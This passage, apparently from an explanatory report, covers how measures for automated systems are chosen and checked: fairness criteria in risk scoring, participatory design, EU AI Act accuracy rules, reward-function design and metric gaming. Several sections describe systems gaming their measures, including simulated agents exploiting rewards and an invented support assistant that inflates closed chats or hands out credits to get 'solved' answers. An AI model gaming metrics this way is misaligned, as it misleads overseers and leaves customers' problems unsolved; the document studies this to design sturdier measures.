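Here FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the precision of the flags, and FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders the program misses. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, and it is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B.

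In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

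Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the scores match how often people reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

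All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranging this gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For group A, x must equal 1 − y, and for group B, x must equal (1 − y)/4. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

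Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold, even approximately, only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human judge would not remove the conflict.

### Which criterion should give way?

The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If the real risk behind a score of 30% were higher in one group, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with that score differently depending on their group. Several of ProPublica's critics took this view. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration crucial for a risk tool, but they don't recommend a way to settle the conflict. Northpointe defended a closely related criterion, equal precision across groups among people rated high-risk.

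ProPublica prioritized error rates. People in group A who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being flagged than similar people in group B.

Chouldechova argues that fairness is an ethical idea rather than a statistical one, and that the harm depends on how people use the score. Suppose a court gives 12 months to anyone flagged as likely to reoffend and 6 months to everyone else. People who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 8.4 months in group A and 6.6 months in group B, even though the flags are equally precise for both groups. If a flag instead led to help finding a job, a false positive would do little harm, and the people the program missed would have more reason to complain.

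Another criterion is to flag the same share of each group. Employers and universities may want or need something like this when they hire or admit people, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

The base rates may be wrong. COMPAS is judged on recorded offences, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a calibrated score predicts arrests rather than crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same problem with health costs. Equalising error rates would not solve it, because the records would also be wrong about who had reoffended.

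The case for preferring calibration is strongest when a person reads the score as a probability and weighs it with other evidence. When a flag automatically leads to something unpleasant, as it did in Amsterdam, there is a better case for giving priority to false positives.

Amsterdam then tried to make Smart Check meet its chosen criterion. Its data scientists reweighted past cases in the training data. For example, among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities. This almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

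The theorems show that precision, false positive rates and miss rates can't all be equal across groups when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. They don't guarantee the first of these side effects, although Lighthouse Reports describes it as mathematically guaranteed. A model that flagged 100 of every 1,000 people in each group, with 60 of the flags correct, would close both gaps even if the base rates differed, but it would miss a larger share of the errors in the group that makes more of them.

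In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but hardly improved how often they found something. The city shelved the project that November.

### Letting the people affected choose

If choosing a metric means choosing between people, one answer is to let those people choose. In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity whose volunteers take donated food to organisations that need it. Somebody has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest saves the volunteer a long drive, but always doing so leaves remote organisations with less.

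The researchers worked with three of the charity's employees, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers. Each participant built a computer model of their own views about who should get a donation. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives more points for a higher place. The system then shows staff its recommendations and explains them.

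Suppose five models rank three shelters, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three models rank them North, East, South, and two rank them East, South, North. North gets 6 points, East gets 7 and South gets 2. East wins, although a simple majority vote would have chosen North, which three of the five models put first. Somebody still has to choose the voting rule and how much each group's votes count.

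In a test on past donations, the resulting system distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants felt that their models represented them and regarded the combined system as fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. But Lee and colleagues found that the way they asked people to build a model might have influenced the beliefs it recorded. The test also couldn't show whether volunteers would accept the trips.

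Participants in the food project disagreed about how to distribute donations, but they all had reasons to want the service to work. In Amsterdam, the people affected objected to having the system at all. From the autumn of 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The city used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, writing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate". The city went ahead. Its project manager told reporters that the council would probably never have approved Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal like the one in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

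The council could therefore change what went into the measure but not decide whether the city should use one. People who think the system should not exist cannot express that view by choosing between fairness metrics. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a later study in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions. The researchers nevertheless recommended involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems.

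Consultation can also leave out the people with most at stake. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (October 2026) examines the official record of a tool that has scored families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since 2016. The county reported consulting "key external stakeholders", but the paper points out that these were mainly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Other researchers had gathered the views of affected families, but no official document records that the county considered those views when designing the tool.

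Another project, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), brought city staff together with ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how a municipal algorithm affects people. The outside participants knew a lot about harm to citizens, but mapping a system gives them no control over its metric.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticises the field for having no shared principles and little accountability, so "participation" can mean anything from a single meeting to a binding vote. *The Right to AI* (2025) is more favourable and cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring a system closer to local values. But it warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing, and that methods suited to one community are hard to extend to a whole country.

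### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the choice of metric a legal matter for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in education, law enforcement and public services, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market:

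| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9(5) | Reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Article 9(8) | Test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance |
| Article 15(1) | Achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout the system's life |
| Article 15(3) | Declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
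| Annex IV | Justify the metrics, and record expected accuracy overall and for specific groups |

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" to be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The provider must define them before testing, so it can't wait for the results and report whichever metric came out best. It may still know from earlier experiments which metric will look good.

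*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission uses "accuracy" in these rules to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for, not the share of correct answers. A provider could therefore declare recall or some other metric. According to *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should give users this information clearly and without "misleading statements".

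The group figures in Annex IV do not settle the conflict between fairness criteria. In the example with groups A and B, a provider could report that 60% of its flags are correct in each group and leave out the false positive rates of 40% and 10%. An authority could question that choice, but the Act does not require any rate to be equal across the groups.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as public services and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the duties, including those in Articles 9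 and 15, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

The standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into practical steps. Providers need not use them, but authorities presume that a provider who follows an officially adopted standard has met the corresponding duty. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but not how many errors of each kind are acceptable. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the researchers could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

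### The skin cancer app

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how much the word "appropriate" leaves open with the example of an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its makers claimed it was 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by calling every mole harmless.

The news headline that the researchers cite describes the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", so it may be the share of the app's all-clears that are correct. That share would be about as high for the program that calls every mole harmless. Either way, the figure means little without the share of melanomas that the app finds.

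Choosing the metric is the first of four decisions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify. The provider must also decide whether to combine several metrics into one. Combining them makes it harder for outsiders to see which trade-offs the provider made.

The third decision is how to measure. A test set of 1,000 patients could be half women and a tenth Black, matching the population on both counts, yet include only five Black women. The overall score would then give almost no information about how well the app works for Black women. If the provider has several photographs of each patient, it must also decide whether to split them between the training and test sets. Keeping each patient's photographs together gives a better estimate of how the app will do with new patients, but makes it harder to balance the test set in other ways.

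The fourth decision is what score is good enough. If the app replaces a dermatologist's check-up for high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only supports a family doctor who would otherwise rely on their own eyes, a lower score may be enough. "As good as a human" is ambiguous, because dermatologists differ in skill and the provider could compare the app with the average one or the best. An entirely new kind of service may have no human equivalent to compare it with.

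### Should the law name the metric?

The main argument for leaving the metric open is that no single metric would suit all the systems the Act covers. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) identifies the huge range of techniques and uses as a central difficulty in implementing the Act. A recall target that made sense for the skin cancer app could lead a welfare office to investigate thousands of honest people. EU product law also normally states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical method to standards, so that the law does not go out of date.

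The objection to letting the provider choose the metric is that it has an interest in the choice. Most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance, and outsiders often lack the access or resources to check whether a metric hides a serious kind of error. The instructions for use go to the organisation that buys the system. An applicant whom the system flags may have quite different views about which errors matter, but has no part in choosing the metric under Articles 9 and 15. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept both arguments. They think uniform metrics and thresholds can't work, and want providers to document the value judgements behind their choices so that authorities can challenge those judgements.

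Aviation takes a middle course, where the regulator limits the harm and engineers work out the metric. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how the permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences become more serious. For a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the limit is one in 1,000 per flight hour.

He applies this to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. After allowing for other causes of failure and for the number of signs on a typical flight, he limits failures due to missed signs to two in 10,000 flights. He then uses that limit to work out how many of 12 successive camera images must show the sign before the system confirms it, and how often the image model may miss the sign in a single image. Current aviation guidance does not explain how to do this last step,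 so his method is an early proposal.

For Smart Check, the equivalent would be a legal limit on how many honest applicants a city may investigate for each error it finds. Engineers could derive a threshold from such a limit fairly easily, but Amsterdam's officials and its Participation Council would probably not have agreed on what the limit should be.

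## How can a measure be designed, checked and revised in practice?

Once the goals for a system are set, someone has to turn them into numbers that a team can compute every week. Published methods start with the desired outcome and turn to the available data later, because teams that start with the data tend to measure whatever it contains.

*Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, separates goals at four levels. Its example is a chatbot that law firms put on their websites:

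| Level | Goal | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that sells the chatbot | Profit | Number of lawyers who subscribe |
| Product | Connect visitors with lawyers and answer simple questions | Meetings booked |
| Users | Lawyers want clients, and visitors want answers | New clients per lawyer; share of visitors who say they got an answer |
| Model | Understand questions and answer them sensibly | Accuracy on test questions |

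These goals can conflict. A model with more legal knowledge can answer more questions by itself, which pleases visitors but sends lawyers fewer clients. A team that looked only at the model's accuracy would not notice this conflict.

The chapter also recommends defining each measure precisely enough that an outsider could recompute it in a dispute before a judge. "Customer satisfaction" is too vague. A better definition is the average star rating from a survey that the company emails each month to a random 5% of subscribing lawyers. Counting the messages in each chat would be easier, but a long chat may mean the visitor is confused.

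Manheim adds that designers should ask what their measurements leave out, imagine how someone could cheat, and set a date for reviewing the metric before they start using it. Together, these sources and the methods below suggest the following procedure:

1. State the intended outcome in words, including what the people affected want.
2. List what the system must not sacrifice to achieve it.
3. Write down the goals of the organisation, the users and the model, and look for conflicts.
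4. Choose one metric to maximise and set limits on the others.
5. Set targets, and specify how to collect the data and compute each number.
6. Look for ways to cheat, and compare the scores with people's judgement of real cases.
7. Test the system, release it, monitor it and review the measure on the planned date.

### One metric to maximise, and limits on the rest

Step 4 comes from Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineering teams. He considers three programs that recognise cats in photographs:

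| Program | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 milliseconds |
| B | 92% | 95 milliseconds |
| C | 95% | 1,500 milliseconds |

Ng suggests deciding what running time is acceptable, say 100 milliseconds, and choosing the most accurate program within that limit, which is B. He finds it unnatural to combine the two criteria in a formula, such as accuracy minus some multiple of the running time. Under his approach, accuracy is the optimising metric, which the team tries to make as high as possible, and running time is a satisficing metric, which only has to be good enough. With several criteria, the team sets limits on all but one. For a speaker that wakes when it hears its name, the team might aim to miss as few calls as possible while allowing at most one mistaken waking every 24 hours.

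People usually find a limit easier to discuss than a weight, but a limit counts even a narrow miss as a failure, as the circuit-board factory's 1% limit on slips does. Limits therefore work best where something changes at the threshold, such as when users begin to notice a delay or the company breaks a law.

A limit can also become a target. Manheim gives the example of the maximum hours an airline crew may work. Once airlines had to log the hours worked, they tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, which may have left crews more overworked than before.

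### Deriving a reward function from objectives

Engineers who train a system by reinforcement learning have to write a reward function. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) proposed a three-step method for doing this that people without training in the field could follow.

The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces them. "Drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then finds at least one measurable quantity, called an outcome variable, for each of these more basic objectives. Time is measured as the length of the trip in seconds. For collisions, the paper suggests peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes). That choice shows how easily a designer can end up measuring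 a proxy, since the emergency braking that prevents a crash also produces a jolt.

The next step removes redundant variables. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose hard braking and sharp turns are the only causes of discomfort. Measuring each costs 2 units, and surveying passengers about discomfort costs 5. The cheapest way to cover discomfort is to measure both braking and turns, for 4 units. Measuring braking alone would leave discomfort uncovered, because turns also cause it. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest selection quickly, even in a large diagram.

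This step conflicts somewhat with Russell and Norvig's advice, because it can replace a result with its causes. If the diagram leaves out a cause, such as a hot cabin, the reward leaves it out too. The car would also lose points for braking hard when it has no passengers to disturb.

The last step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between invented trips. Suppose the only terms are time and money, and a minute is worth between $0 and $1 to her. She is first asked whether she would take a trip that is 10 minutes faster but costs $5 more. If she would, a minute is worth at least $0.50 to her, and the next question raises the extra cost to $7.50. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. With more terms, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. The number of questions needed grows a little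 faster than the number of terms.

Every question falls inside the remaining region, so the answers can never contradict one another, and the method therefore cannot detect a mistake. If a minute is worth $0.60 to the person and she wrongly refuses the first offer, the range becomes $0 to $0.50, and her later answers, though all correct, lead to an estimate of $0.50.

Shi and Knox give proofs and algorithms but no experiments. Nobody has yet shown that non-experts can list their objectives well, draw a correct causal diagram or answer the questions consistently.

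### What experts do when they write rewards

The evidence is better on how people write rewards without such a method. Knox and colleagues found that driving researchers adjusted their rewards by trial and error, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of doing so.

They asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

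They could have used the score itself as the reward, by giving 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it. Almost all (97%) added hints anyway. In the end, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task in every layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good:

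| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points each time. Most participants (83%) ranked how good each state was in this way, which is the same mistake as rewarding a robot for standing on the top rung of a ladder. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

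Participants also overfitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. The researchers retested every reward participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people whose rewards could be compared, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one algorithm. With one person's discarded reward, the agent avoided hunger for about 28 steps per training episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward. Doing better under just one of three algorithms is a lenient test of overfitting, but a larger experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then changed only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, so a reward's success under one setting barely predicted its success under the other.

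The study used one simple task with a known true score, which most real projects lack. Its advice to define the reward twice is still widely useful. One definition states the task, and the other is a training setting that engineers may change to help the system learn. Engineers can then judge every version of the system by the first definition, however often they adjust the second.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

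Training an agent to find out whether a reward is any good takes time. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient checks the reward directly, by comparing how it ranks courses of events with how a person ranks them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

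In their driving example, a safe trip is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash is worth 4, which is more than staying parked. Suppose a passenger would rather stay parked than take the gamble but otherwise ranks the four options in the same order as the reward does. Five of the six pairs of options then match, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a crash is worth −100 instead, the gamble is worth −1, so all six pairs match and the coefficient rises to 1.

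The coefficient treats every pair as equally important. A reward that ranks staying parked above a safe trip, and gets the other five pairs right, also scores 0.67, although it would keep the car parked forever. Designers should check which pairs are wrong as well as the total. Adding safe hints by shaping with potentials does not change the coefficient if all the trips start from the same situation.

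In a first study, access to the coefficient raised 11 practitioners' success at choosing between ready-made rewards by 41%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) describes a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners chose eight reward weights so that a simulated spacecraft would land on a pad. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip, while six of them also saw the coefficient.

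| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Landings on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower mental workload. The difference in landings was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The average of 20% and its standard error are consistent with a group of five in which one person's weights always worked and the others' never did. In that case, one more person with working weights would have doubled the average. The study is encouraging evidence that a simple summary helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

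### Rewards from imagined events

Somebody must produce clips before they can be compared, which may be expensive or dangerous if the system controls insulin doses. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposed a method that avoids this. Two language models, one playing a person with an interest in the outcome and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in at most two features, collects answers about which is better, and fits the features' weights to those answers. It chooses the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far.

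The researchers tested the method on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, each with two known rewards to recover. A language model answered the questions after reading the kind of description of the aims that a careful person might write. For one of the insulin rewards, the method reached a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote a reward directly from the same description. For one of the traffic rewards, the method did worse, with a coefficient of about zero compared with 0.27 for direct writing.

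The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people could judge invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train systems on the resulting rewards. They checked the rankings on 500 sequences of events from agents trained on the true reward. Such agents may never try the exploits that a faulty reward would encourage.

Other methods automate the whole loop, with a language model proposing rewards, training agents and revising the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 variations on such methods and found that only four clearly helped. Automation makes it quicker to revise a reward, but here it also made it quicker to score well on a faulty benchmark, where better scores did not always mean better behaviour. Nine of the 67 agents trained to walk or crawl in a simulated human body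 earned more than 75% of the available reward, but two of the researchers judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that hopped backwards scored about as well. A robot that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with a force equal to the weight of about 300 kilograms.

### Keep the metric or change it?

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville advise choosing a metric first and concentrating on it, while the failures above are a reason to change it whenever a fault appears. Ng gives the best practical case for a fixed metric. Much of a team's progress consists of dozens of gains as small as a rise in accuracy from 95.0% to 95.1%, which nobody can notice by using the app. If the metric changes every week, the team can't add these gains up. The team may also keep changing the metric until its favourite version scores best.

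But Ng expects the first choice to be imperfect. He asks teams starting a new application to choose a metric and test data in less than a week and to replace them quickly if they prove wrong. The sign to look for is that the metric ranks version A above version B when the team thinks B is better for the product. He gives three possible causes:

- Users upload many photographs of kittens, but the test data contain mostly adult cats.
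- The team has tried so many ideas on the same data that it has fitted the program to them.
- Version A is more accurate at finding cats but sometimes lets through pornography.

The problems with kittens and overfitting require new test data. Only the pornography problem requires a new metric, perhaps one with a heavy penalty for each pornographic image.

A team can follow both pieces of advice by keeping its metric between planned reviews and changing it early only for a serious failure. It should write down the reason for each change before seeing which version of the system benefits, then rescore the older versions on the new metric. A week is long enough to choose a metric for cat photographs, because a poor choice does little harm. But if a system could injure someone in its first week of use, the team needs to look for faults in the metric before release.

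A computer can help with that search. In simulations of a self-driving car, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested draft rewards in situations chosen to expose their faults. This led to good rewards faster than testing in random situations or in ones that looked difficult. In one of the chosen situations, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the draft reward led to a crash.

### Making a measure harder to cheat

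Manheim proposes several defences, mostly with human organisations in mind:

| Defence | How it helps | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | Neglecting one part of the goal lowers some other score | More complicated, and no help if the same trick works on all of them |
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a metric they do not know | They work it out over time, learn less from their scores and may lose trust |
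| Random weights | Cheating on any one part becomes a less reliable way to gain | Seems unfair, and the weights match the goal less well |
| Judgement after the fact | Evaluators can ignore a score that somebody has gamed | Delays feedback and allows favouritism |

Testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat in every exam. Manheim suggests making judgement after the fact fairer by announcing the possible metrics beforehand and letting an independent party decide only which ones to discard. He also considers not measuring at all if the metric would do more harm than good.

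These defences work differently on a system in training. Secrecy has fewer drawbacks, because the system cannot feel unfairly treated and engineers can keep some metrics out of the reward. But if they repeatedly choose the version that does best on a hidden metric, they are still selecting for high scores on that metric. Randomising the weights achieves little if the system maximises its average score without knowing the weights in advance, because the result is the same as using the average weights every time.

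### A customer-support assistant from start to finish

In this invented example, a broadband provider has an assistant that chats with customers about faults and bills. The provider judges the assistant by the share of conversations that close without a human, because each of these saves staff time and the logs already contain the number. Version A closes 60% of conversations this way. Engineers train version B to raise the share, and it reaches 80%.

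Before replacing A, the company assigns 10,000 customers' problems at random to each version and follows up on what happened:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Solved without a human | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| Passed to a human | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Solved by a human | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Solved in total | 8,400 | 7,000 |

B solves 400 more problems by itself, but it also closes 1,600 more conversations without solving the problem. It asks customers so many questions before offering to transfer them to a human that they give up. If a customer comes back the next day, the logs record a new conversation. B may close that one as well, so one unsolved problem can count as two successes.

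The company starts again by stating the outcome it wants, which is to fix a customer's connection or bill soon and with little effort. The assistant must not achieve this by giving false information, keeping people from reaching a human, or neglecting customers who write in a less common language. The company also wants to control its costs, which conflicts with customers' wish to reach a person quickly.

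The company chooses to maximise the share of problems solved. A problem counts as solved if the fault has gone and the customer does not raise it again by chat, phone or email within 14 days. The total includes customers who gave up and those the assistant passed to staff. Customers who do not come back may have given up, so the company phones 400 of them, chosen at random, for each version. For version B, 82% of customers did not come back, but only 85% of those phoned said the problem was solved, which gives 70% overall. The company sets a target of 88%, the rate its staff achieved before it had an assistant.

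The team then looks for ways the assistant could cheat the metric. The assistant could turn away difficult cases, but the metric counts those as unsolved. It could make the company hard to contact again, but the team would see this in the phone calls. It could also pass every customer to staff, so the team limits the average cost per chat. Each chat costs $0.50, and passing it to a human adds $8.

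Engineers build version C, which hands over a problem when it is unsure of the answer, and version D, which hands over much more often. They try both on stored conversations and then in another randomised test:

| | Requirement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | As high as possible, at least 88% | 84% | 70% | 91% | 93% |
| Chats with false information | At most 3% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
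| Requests for a human met within 10 minutes | At least 90% | 93% | 55% | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the worst-served language | At least 80% | 81% | 62% | 84% | 88% |
| Average cost per problem | At most $4.50 | $3.70 | $2.10 | $4.10 | $6.10 |
| Closed without a human | None | 60% | 80% | 55% | 30% |

Version C wins, although it does worse than A and B on the original metric. D solves slightly more problems but costs too much and leaves customers waiting for staff. The company can also check what its choice implies about the value of solving a problem. Per 100 problems, C solves 21 more than B for $200 more, or about $9.50 per extra problem. D solves two more than C for another $200, or $100 per extra problem. On these two criteria, C is the right choice if solving one more problem is worth between $9.50 and $100 to the company.

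After releasing C, the company has staff read 200 random chats a month and schedules a review for three months later. Engineers then train version E, using customers' answers on the phone as the reward. In a trial, E appears to solve 95% of problems at an average cost of $4.00. But staff who compare chats without knowing which version produced them prefer C's. They find that E gives one customer in ten a $20 credit, and many of these customers then say the matter is settled even though their connection still fails.

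At the review, the company adds credits to the cost and begins testing the connection or checking the bill instead of relying on the customer's word. It then scores both versions again. C, which gives a credit to one customer in a hundred, now costs $4.30 per problem and solves 90%. E costs $6.00 and solves 86%, so the company keeps C.
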